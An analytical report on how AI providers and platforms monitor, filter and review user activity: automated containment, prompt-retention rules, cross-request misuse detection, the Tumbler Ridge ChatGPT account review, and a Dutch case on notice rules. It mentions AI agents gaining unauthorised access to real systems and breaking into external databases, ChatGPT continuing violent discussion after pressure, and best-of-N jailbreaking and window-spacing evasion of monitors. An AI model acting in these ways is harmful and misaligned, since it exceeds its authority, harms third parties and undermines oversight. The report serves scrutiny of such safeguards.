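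The argument for letting a filter act before asking is speed. Microsoft reports that in an incident at the direct-selling company QNET, Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first detection, taking 102 seconds to decide and 26 to act. An analyst would have had trouble matching that, particularly at night. But this is one success chosen by the vendor, and part of Microsoft's timeline puts the user's opening of the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, before the first detection at 09:23. An earlier Microsoft post gives an average of three minutes to halt a ransomware attack.

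Figures on mistakes are harder to find. Microsoft says it keeps the confidence for containment actions at 99% or higher, and defines confidence as precision, the share of detections that are correct. That is far better than the 9% in the earlier example of a million messages. The older post, which draws on data from 2024, gave a figure "above 99.99%" and reported that Microsoft had disabled or contained 120,000 compromised accounts in six months. For 120,000 containments, an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean 12 wrongly contained accounts, and one in 100 would mean 1,200. These are not estimates of what happened, since the two percentages may not measure the same thing. Microsoft doesn't give an actual count of mistakes in either place, though the range is wide enough that one would be useful.

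Microsoft runs the record-only stage itself. It tests new detectors in audit mode, then deploys them gradually and keeps checking their precision. This gives it far more data than any one customer could collect. But the 99% is an average over many organisations, so a company whose administrators' routine network activity looks unusual could have a worse rate.

A security team can select an action in Defender's Action center and undo it, re-enabling an account or releasing an isolated computer. Isolation also has a time limit. Undoing a mistake restores the employee's access but not the working time they lost while locked out. Microsoft warns that a company's own script for keeping employees' accounts active could accidentally re-enable one that Defender disabled during an attack.

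Automatic containment also creates a new weakness for attackers to exploit. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes how an attacker could trigger the defences so that they shut an organisation out of its own systems. A record-only trial wouldn't reveal this weakness, because a filter that only logs can't lock anyone out.

Microsoft is adding more automatic actions. *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview of vulnerability shielding, which protects systems with a known flaw until the customer installs a fix. The shielding is on by default and applies controls automatically during an attack.

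### Who can change the settings

These settings can give an organisation oversight of its filters, because its administrators can test a filter on their own traffic, choose a threshold, and return to record-only mode if blocking causes problems. Model Armor also lets an organisation set minimum protections for all its AI applications, so individual teams can't weaken their filters below that level. This oversight depends on someone reading the logs and answering the approval requests, as the expired approvals in Defender illustrate.

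Employees usually have no say in the threshold or the filter's response, and in record-only mode they may not know that a reviewer is reading their prompts. Under Microsoft's guidance on Defender's automated investigations, analysts approve or reject actions, but end users aren't prompted or notified. If Defender's attack disruption feature disables someone's account by mistake, they may first find out when they can't sign in, and they then have to persuade the help desk that they aren't the attacker.

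Google advises companies to let users report wrongly blocked content, and to use the reports to adjust the filter. Companies would have to build the reporting feature into their own applications, and neither the inspect setting nor the block setting in Model Armor requires them to.

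## Who keeps the logs and who reads the alerts

A company that runs a prompt filter in record-only mode decides what to log and which employees may read it. The AI model's developer often wants records too, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. But those records contain the company's confidential work, so the two companies have to agree on who stores them, whose software searches them and who reads the alerts.

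### Misuse spread over many requests

A filter that judges one exchange at a time can miss an attack split into harmless-looking questions. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). A person asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect.

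Attackers can also use best-of-N jailbreaking, in which they send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hope that one gets through. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But 300 nearly identical requests are easy to spot in a log. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as reasons for keeping records.

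Stolen credentials are another reason. Companies connect their software to a model with a key, a string of characters that works like a password. A thief who copies the key can send requests in the company's name, and each one looks ordinary by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. If an insurer normally uses its key to summarise claims during office hours, a run of questions about network security at 3 a.m. suggests that someone else has the key.

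Providers publish some of their findings in threat intelligence reports. Anthropic's September 2026 report described an operation against about 50 organisations (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A filter that checked only one of those tasks would have been unlikely to detect the operation. Once a provider has linked the sessions, it can suspend the accounts and warn the targets.

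Outsiders can verify little of an account like this. The underlying conversations may well contain victims' data and working attack methods, so a provider would struggle to publish them. A targeted organisation could compare the report with its own server logs, but only if it knew it was one of the 50.

Records can also reveal when an agent exceeds its instructions, even if nobody intended harm. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists this "autonomous misbehavior" as a risk of the company's most capable models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

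### Thirty days of retention

Many banks, law firms and hospitals want zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and set a 30-day retention period for conversations with these models on every platform that offered them. Nothing changed for ordinary Claude subscribers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

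By default, no Anthropic employee could read the retained conversations. If an automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic would delete each conversation after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. A false positive could therefore leave a harmless but confidential conversation on file about 24 times as long as unflagged ones, even if the customer never noticed the flag.

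Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it acknowledged a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt the same rule, but called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, also declined because it would have had to expose its private test questions.

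According to Anthropic, companies in regulated industries generally understood the security argument, but many still found the rule hard to accept. If Anthropic stored their data, they had to notify their customers and update contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already had the necessary training and clearance. They accepted that a person should check the flags, but wanted their own employees to do it.

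### Records in the customer's own cloud

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it designed with more than 100 customers. Under EFS, a customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.

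When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team, which can feed the case into its existing alert system. The case contains no prompts or responses, Pogorelec reports, so an analyst must look up the conversations in the company's own storage to check it. Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo, said in a statement carried by Help Net Security, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

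Customers turn on the storage, the encryption keys and the fully automated review separately, so an administrator who wants to rule out human review by Anthropic has to make sure the fully automated review is on. The filters that check single requests keep working whichever options the customer chooses.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the rolling window. Help Net Security criticises this because an attacker could space out the steps of an attack. For example, six steps taken ten days apart would span 50 days, and a 30-day window would never contain more than three or four of them.

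While customers waited for EFS, Anthropic let eligible ones use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. On Amazon's services, this exemption covers internal use until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. Only weeks after calling the records essential, Anthropic agreed to do without them for some of its largest customers. The exemption is easier to defend for a big bank, which is unlikely to run an extortion campaign. But a thief may well want the bank's key, and Anthropic had wanted the records partly to detect such thefts.

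EFS reached its first customers in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026) confirmed the first deployments a day later. On 25 November, EFS was still in public beta and not yet available to customers who use Claude through Microsoft Foundry.

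### OpenAI's zero-retention offer

On 19 August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero data retention to eligible business customers. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, its own system for finding patterns across requests.

According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the consultancy Convective's reading of the technical guide, the system encrypts a prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage if a classifier refers the exchange for closer checking or a sampling rule selects it. The customer must keep them there for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are, but no copy of them.

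"Zero retention" therefore refers to OpenAI's servers. Under both companies' designs, the customer can end up storing as much as a month of its own conversations with the model.

Storing only a selection of requests protects privacy but could hide a pattern. Suppose an attacker spreads a plan over 40 requests, none suspicious enough for the classifier to refer, and the system stores a random 1% of requests, a hypothetical rate. A pattern needs at least two requests, and the chance that the system stores two or more of the 40 is about 6%. A classifier that refers mildly suspicious requests would catch more.

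OpenAI began introducing the system in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed it as an option for approved customers who set up their own storage. The zero-retention offer doesn't cover people with personal ChatGPT plans.

The table compares the designs for customers who buy directly from the developer and, in the case of EFS, turn on all three options.

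| | Anthropic's rule from June 2026 | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs detection | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who reviews alerts | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, while OpenAI sees only category and severity |
| Who can act on an alert | Anthropic | The customer's staff | The customer's staff and OpenAI |

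On Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud company operates EFS, and the data stays in that company's environment. A Bedrock customer who uses Fable 5.1 with neither EFS nor the temporary exemption has to let Amazon keep the conversations for human review.

### How confidential the records are

Wherever the customer keeps the conversations, detection software has to decrypt them to search them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* therefore distinguishes a promise that a company's employees can't see the data from a promise that its systems can't. OpenAI and Anthropic make only the first promise. The customer has to trust that the software reports exactly what the provider says it reports.

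Remote attestation could reduce the need for trust by letting a customer verify which program is running on a distant computer. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, presents it as one of several ways to give customers stronger guarantees than a written policy can. Tetali also lists software updates among the unsolved problems. An update could change what the detector looks for, so a customer who has verified one version would have to verify the next.

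OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even for customers with zero retention, because US providers have to report such material. It can also withdraw a customer's zero retention for a particular model.

Storing the records creates a legal risk for the customer. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, the court made OpenAI keep conversations it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI said this didn't affect zero-retention customers, because it had never kept their data. If a company now stores a month of conversations, a court could order it to hand them over in a lawsuit involving it.

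### When only the customer gets the alert

Besides preserving confidentiality, review by the customer draws on local knowledge. If a Claude user at a bank spends a week probing the bank's servers for weaknesses, an Anthropic reviewer could read every prompt and still not know whether the bank had authorised a security test. The bank's own analyst can ask the head of the testing team. The university analysts who dismissed the tunnel alerts had the same kind of knowledge.

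The flags go to the customer, whose staff "take it from there", so the customer has to find people to do the work. At a company with a small security team, Safety Cases could sit unread, much as unanswered approval requests in Microsoft Defender expire after seven days. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe any step for handling unread cases.

Dividing the review among customers also gives each reviewer less experience of real attacks. If 1,000 companies use such a system and each has one real attack and ten false alerts a year, a central team would see about 19 real attacks a week and learn to recognise them. Each company's own analysts would see only one a year, and after several false alerts they could easily mistake it for another false alert. The provider would also struggle to count its detector's false positives unless customers reported what they found.

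The design works worst when the customer is the one misusing the AI. A criminal group that passed the eligibility checks under the name of a plausible company would receive the alerts about its own attacks. It could then change its methods, just as an attacker can use a visible refusal to find wording that gets through. Careful vetting makes this less likely, and the banks that helped design EFS seem unlikely to misuse it. But even at a legitimate customer, a dishonest employee on the security team could close a case about their own account.

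An honest company may also have reasons to keep quiet. Pogorelec notes that the monitoring can catch agents breaking into external systems without their users intending it. If a retailer learns that its agent has broken into a supplier's database, telling the supplier could lead to a lawsuit. The alert goes only to the retailer, so the supplier may never hear about the break-in. Review by a provider doesn't guarantee a warning either. OpenAI did not refer a flagged ChatGPT account to police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

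OpenAI keeps more power to act, because it can use an alert's category and severity to decide whether to enforce its rules against a customer, even one that ignores the alert. But its staff can't read the conversation to check for a false positive, so they may have to accept the software's classification. A customer who appeals can share the relevant material, but a law firm that lost access by mistake might have to choose between showing OpenAI a client's privileged documents and doing without the model.

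OpenAI reserves the right to end zero retention for a customer when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its staff can then read flagged content. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. This is fair to honest companies, but it also gives a company that is misusing the service time to stop.

Attacks spread across several customers are even harder to detect. A thief might steal keys from five companies and send 20 suspicious requests with each. If the pattern becomes visible only after 50 requests, no company could find it in its own records, but someone who could see all 100 requests would. Anthropic justified its original retention rule partly by the need to connect activity "across time and accounts", but didn't say in its announcement of EFS whether the software can still connect accounts belonging to different customers.

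The software could probably compare activity across companies in principle, because the same provider operates it for many of them. An alert based on that comparison would have to tell one bank something about another bank's traffic, unless it contained only technical details such as the thief's network address. OpenAI's staff might notice five alerts of the same category in one week. That would be a reason to ask the five customers for more information, but it wouldn't show that the same person had caused all five alerts.

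### The employee in the log

These systems offer confidentiality to the company that buys them. An employee who asks Claude how to report a manager's misconduct, or whether a new medicine causes drowsiness at work, may prefer to have a stranger at Anthropic hold the record rather than the employer. Under the June rule, Anthropic restricted its reviewers and logged each access. With EFS, the employer sets the access policy and audit logging for records in its own cloud.

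Many employers already monitor staff for what security teams call insider risk, and they have good reasons to investigate a stolen account. Local law may require employers to disclose the monitoring to staff, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention disclosure. Anthropic's apps notify users when a request falls back from Fable to a weaker model, but if the software flags a pattern across three weeks of a person's work, the alert goes to the security team. An analyst could read the conversations, decide the flag was a false positive and close the case without the employee finding out.

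## A flagged ChatGPT account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

When software flags an employee's conversations with an AI model, the employer's security team may be the only people who read them. When the flagged conversations are from a personal ChatGPT account, they are read by OpenAI staff, who can ban the user and tell the police.

In June 2025 OpenAI reviewed a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenarios involving gun violence. It banned the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 the owner, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide.

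### Four separate decisions

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, 16 days after the attack. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to law enforcement. They found a violation, but not the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before going to the police.

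OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as it stood in April. Classifiers and other tools scan conversations for signs of a violation. A trained reviewer reads each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, find a violation or escalate it. Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the risk.

| Decision | Who makes it | Result in this case | What OpenAI has changed or promised |
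|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone need to read this account? | Automated system | Flagged in June 2025 | Periodic checks of the detection thresholds |
| Did the user break the rules? | Reviewers | Banned | No change announced in the letter |
| Should the police know? | Reviewers and, reportedly, senior leaders | No referral | Looser criteria, help from outside experts, direct contacts with Canadian police |
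| Has a banned user come back? | Automated system | Second account missed | Better detection, with priority for the highest-risk users |

The detector flagged the first account for human review about eight months before the attack. It might have done so sooner, since the lawsuits against OpenAI allege that the violent conversations began in December 2024. But a lower detection threshold would only have sent the account to reviewers earlier, and they would have applied the same referral rule to decide whether to tell the police.

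### The debate inside OpenAI

OpenAI says it considered alerting the Canadian authorities, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the details. About a dozen staff reviewed the account, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026). Some saw an intent to commit real-world violence, and several employees urged senior leaders to tell the police, according to The Peak.

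British Columbia's later lawsuit alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province cites whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*. The lawsuit therefore doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's account.

If the reports are right, the most worried reviewers could read the conversations but couldn't refer them to the police, so they had what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access but lacked causal power. Someone has to settle disagreements over referrals, though, because if any one of a dozen reviewers could send a case to the police, the most easily alarmed reviewer would in effect set the threshold.

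It is also unclear how much the reviewers read. On 8 December 2026, a California court unsealed a complaint that quotes the chat logs at length. *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter’s conversations with ChatGPT* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that by May 2025, the month before the ban, the user had moved from violent fiction to discussing possible attacks on two real places. ChatGPT at first refused to discuss each attack, then continued when the user pressed. No court has tested the complaint's allegations.

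If the reviewers read those conversations, they saw real locations, and their decision shows how strict the rule was. If they read only a few exchanges that the detector picked out, part of the problem was the review itself, which looser referral criteria wouldn't fix. O'Leary's phrase "what we could see at that time" fits either explanation.

Lack of time can also limit a review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. But a dozen people looked at this one account, which suggests that it got a good deal of attention.

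Even with plenty of time, reviewers know little about a user beyond the conversations. Local police already knew this user because of a fire at the family home, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). A referral would have let the police consider the conversations alongside what they knew. British Columbia alleges that a warning could have prevented the attack. It might have, but nobody can be sure what the police would have found or done in the summer of 2025.

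### What counts as imminent

Newsday quotes OpenAI's threshold for referral as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the reviewers were arguably right that it wasn't imminent. A rule like this works for someone who announces an attack for tomorrow, but it works badly for a serious but slow threat, because a reviewer who closes the case in June has no particular reason to reopen it in January.

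By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had made the criteria more flexible. They now cover users who pose a risk of imminent violence but haven't discussed its target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases. According to its April post, OpenAI still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, so it seems mainly to have changed the evidence it needs to find one.

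O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. That may well be true, but OpenAI reached this view knowing what the user later did. A fairer test would be to give new reviewers the case without identifying details, mixed in with similar cases where no violence followed, and see which ones they referred.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so it may have loosened them before the attack. If it did, it could have reviewed the accounts it had banned under the stricter criteria, but she doesn't mention doing so.

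### The second account

After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which it shared with the police. The company already had a system for catching banned users who return. O'Leary doesn't explain how she got past it, or whether the detector that flagged the first account also flagged the second.

*‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) describes an exchange, six months before the attack, about a mass shooting. That would have been around August 2025, after the ban, so it presumably happened on the second account.

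Banning someone without telling the police can leave everyone knowing less about that person. The user learns from the ban that OpenAI has noticed, and any new account starts without a history. A reviewer who sees one worrying message on the new account can't know that colleagues have already banned the same person. OpenAI could instead keep the original account open and monitor it, but it would then be serving someone it considered dangerous. If OpenAI refers the case to the police, they can deal with the person, whichever account that person uses.

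Better account matching would help, but it will also produce false positives. A system that matches accounts by device, for example, could lock out a banned user's flatmate who uses the same computer.

### More referrals and more innocent people

Lowering the referral threshold would also mean referring more people who would never have committed violence, because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Most flags were wrong for the same reason in the example of a million messages.

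Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers assess 100,000 flagged accounts in a year, and ten belong to people who will carry out an attack. Under a strict rule, the reviewers refer five of the ten and 0.1% of the others to the police, about 105 accounts in total. Under a looser rule, they refer nine of the ten and 2% of the others, about 2,009 accounts. With the looser rule, the police learn of four more attackers and also receive the private conversations of about 1,900 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 475 for each additional attacker.

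Whether that is acceptable depends a lot on what the police do next. A quiet visit might help someone in a crisis. But Storyboard18 reports that critics fear a form of "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to an innocent person's home. OpenAI has argued that too many referrals could distress young people, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the law firm Edelson that is highly critical of the company. OpenAI's April post says people can appeal enforcement decisions such as bans, but it describes no way to contest a referral or learn of one.

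Some people objected to referrals on principle well before the case became public. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the angry reaction in 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that reviewers could pass threatening conversations to the police. The company has to scan a vast number of conversations to find the few it refers, so BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* treats privacy as a question of surveillance by companies as well as governments. Referrals may also reduce safety if people with violent thoughts stop talking about them because they fear a police visit.

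Canadian ministers were more concerned about the missed warning. They met OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa two days before O'Leary's letter and later called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. At their request, OpenAI agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. The Logic, which published McIntyre's article, also reported that the federal government had threatened to legislate unless OpenAI made changes.

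OpenAI wrote the referral rule and decided whether the account met it. Van Dort argues for a legal duty to report serious online threats, which would let legislators set the threshold. But if a company could be punished for a missed threat and never for a needless referral, it would have good reason to refer almost anything. Public pressure already encourages over-referral, because a missed attacker is much more likely to become international news than a mistaken police visit.

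### Lawsuits and referral figures

Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in Northern California. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that plaintiffs including school staff and students filed 30 more in early September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, attributed the new suits to OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

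OpenAI then filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 21 September the province also sued, seeking money for the town's recovery and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. By 8 December, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting.

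The chat logs became public because a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep them sealed. The company had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and a US law against disclosing users' electronic communications. The judge found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the US law applies to ChatGPT, and noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed narrow redactions, including advice about weapons. OpenAI had its own reasons to want the logs sealed, since they contain ChatGPT's replies, but the ruling also leaves it unclear how well the US law protects other users' conversations.

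On 30 October OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It also plans to have ChatGPT answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). If the system is wrong about someone, a cautious answer does much less harm than a referral to the police.

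Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for the 200 referrals, so the figure can't show whether the looser criteria led to more of them. It also can't show how many of the people referred were dangerous. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. To judge the threshold, readers would need to know how many accounts the reviewers assessed and what the police found after each referral. OpenAI can count the accounts it reviews, but it may never learn what the police found.

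## The right to be told: a Dutch case against X and the rules on notice

OpenAI has not promised to tell users when it refers them to the police. EU law requires online platforms to tell users about many milder measures, including making their posts harder to find. Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, tested this requirement in a case against X, formerly Twitter.

### Five days out of the search results

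On 11 October 2023 Mekić shared a news article about criticism of an EU proposal that would have services scan private chats to combat child sexual abuse. The post contained the word "kinderporno", Dutch for child pornography. X's filter selected posts containing certain words, and after flagging this one it restricted his whole account.

X stopped suggesting his account when people began typing his name, left his posts out of search results and hid them from the timelines of people who didn't follow him. X did not notify him. He found out from other users two days later and complained, and he got an automatic reply that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases".

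On 16 October, five days after the restriction began, X reviewed the post, decided the restriction was a mistake and lifted it, again without telling Mekić. X did not identify the post until 12 January 2024, in a letter from its lawyer. X also described safeguards meant to keep the filter from restricting journalists and researchers, and its lawyers argued in court that Mekić was a journalist writing a doctorate on automated decisions.

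Mekić brought two cases and represented himself in both. One was a small claim about his paid subscription and X's duties as a platform, and the other was about his personal data.

### The duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, requires companies that host users' content to give reasons when they restrict it as illegal or against their terms. They must describe the restriction and its duration, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the rule the user supposedly broke and the ways to challenge the decision. Most companies had to comply from February 2024, but the duty applied earlier to very large platforms such as X.

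X argued that it had restricted an account, not specific posts. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) rejected this on 5 July, reasoning that hiding an account also hides the posts on it. None of X's messages met the standard for notice. The automatic reply didn't mention the restriction, and the lawyer's letter didn't explain how to appeal. X also claimed to have sent an email in November, but it couldn't show that Mekić had received it, and the judge found the wording too general anyway.

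X also argued that its enormous number of posts made individual explanations disproportionate. The judge replied that large platforms have greater obligations under the DSA. Leerssen (2024) notes in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that Article 17 has no general exception for proportionality, only narrow ones for deceptive commercial content and law enforcement. Companies must also give the reasons without being asked.

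Mekić won only part of what he asked for. The judge found that X had breached Article 17 but refused to declare its conduct unlawful, because Mekić now knew why X had restricted him and had claimed no harm from the missing explanation. The judge also refused to order X to provide a full statement of reasons. X had never told Mekić how to appeal, but he no longer needed to know because he had already gone to court.

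That reasoning is understandable in a single case, but it gives a platform little incentive to comply. If X explains itself only to people who sue, it saves the expense of explaining itself to everyone else, and by explaining itself in court it already meets much of the claimant's demand.

Mekić did better with his contract claim. X's terms let it stop a paid service at any time and for any reason. The judge considered this term unfair to consumers and therefore not binding. Mekić got back $1.87 of his subscription and was awarded €162.43 in costs. Unlike the Republican National Committee in its dispute with Google over Gmail, he was a customer of the company whose filter had affected him. The judge didn't have to decide whether someone with a free account could claim damages.

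X also had to give him a contact point that didn't rely solely on automated tools, or pay €100 a day up to a maximum of €100,000.

Article 20 of the DSA separately requires all but the smallest online platforms to give users at least six months to complain free of charge. Platforms must not decide these complaints by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The original decision can still be made entirely by software, so users are guaranteed human involvement only if they complain.

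Article 17 covers restrictions on content that users provide, so it probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to tell a user that a hidden safeguard had weakened Claude's own answer.

### Decisions made by software alone

A different judge at the Amsterdam District Court (2024) had ruled a day earlier on the data case, which depended on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. People can also request information about the logic behind such a decision and its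 likely consequences.

X argued that its decision to restrict Mekić wasn't automated because people had set the filter's parameters. The judge disagreed because nobody had taken part in the decision itself. A later review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority to change the decision and considers all the relevant information.

The EU's Court of Justice had already gone further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same logic, Article 22 may still apply when a security team confirms nearly every flag, even though a person clicks the final button.

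The Amsterdam judge gave two reasons why the restriction affected Mekić significantly. Mekić used the account professionally, so losing reach affected his work. X might also have reported him to an American child protection organisation, which could have led to a criminal complaint and trouble entering the United States. The second reason is weaker, because X denied making a report and the judge found too little evidence of one. Someone who only posts holiday photos for a few friends might have trouble showing a significant effect.

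A Belgian court reached a similar conclusion about Meta's restrictions on the politician Tom Vandendriessche. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court held that deleting his posts and putting warnings on his page didn't affect him significantly enough, but reducing his reach did, because it limited his ability to spread political messages. Meta relied on the exception for contracts and lost. Leerssen reports that Vandendriessche received €27,279 in damages, compared with Mekić's $1.87.

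The Amsterdam judge accepted that X may restrict an account while it investigates, and did not forbid it to do so automatically. The judge criticised X only for how it informed Mekić. X should have told him about the restriction when it imposed it, and explained what would happen next and the possible consequences, so that he could object. Under this ruling, a deployer can let a filter act before anyone has checked the flag, as long as the deployer tells the affected person immediately.

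### What X could keep secret

The judge ordered X to give Mekić a proper copy of his data or pay €4,000 a day. The copy had to include any reputation scores and the entries about him in Guano, X's internal record of every action taken on an account. X objected that this would reveal trade secrets but hardly explained how. Mekić hadn't asked for the filter's algorithm, and the judge noted that the right of access wouldn't have entitled him to it.

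X then released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out. The court later upheld penalty payments against X, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. By the time of X's appeal, Mekić had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

X's argument resembled the one Anthropic made about probing, that people who learn how a filter responds can find ways around it. Irion, Leerssen and Metikos disputed this in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an expert opinion on the right of access. They argued that Guano data shows the results of moderation, not its logic, and that nobody was likely to reconstruct the logic from one man's records.

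On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely agreed with Mekić. The judges read the unredacted notes and considered X's objections section by section, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X couldn't explain why showing Mekić the labels on his own content would help anyone evade its systems. The spam labels were few and partly out of date, and the notes on account security contained little he didn't already know.

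X could withhold the names of its employees, which Mekić didn't want. It could also withhold the exact times of automated actions, because someone running bots could use the times to work out how quickly X's defences respond. Mekić could see the dates instead.

This answers the probing argument more usefully than accepting or rejecting it outright. A provider that fears misuse can withhold the details that would help an attacker and disclose the rest, and a court can review that choice without making those details public. Still, the ruling came two and a half years after the restriction, which lasted five days.

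### Why the regulator declined to act

Few users would go to court over this, so enforcement depends largely on regulators. In October 2023 Mekić asked the Dutch consumer authority, ACM, to act against X. ACM refused in March 2024 because, according to its *Afwijzing handhavingsverzoek* (2024), Dutch law didn't yet give it the power to enforce the DSA, X had already lifted the restriction, and the dispute was before a court. It also noted that only a few X users had reported the same experience.

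As with missing email, few complaints may only mean that few people noticed. Mekić had more than 20,000 followers and heard about his restriction from other users. Anyone could confirm it fairly easily by searching for his name. Leerssen points out that users would struggle to prove subtler measures, such as a platform recommending their posts less often, and suggests that auditors and researchers with access to platforms' data may have to detect such measures.

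After the appeal, members of the Dutch parliament asked who would make X comply. The state secretary for justice, Van Bruggen (2026), answered in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that enforcing a civil judgment is up to the parties. She also agreed that everyone should be able to use the right of access regardless of their legal knowledge or means, though the person who had just used it successfully was a legal academic.

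### The AI Act's rule on human oversight

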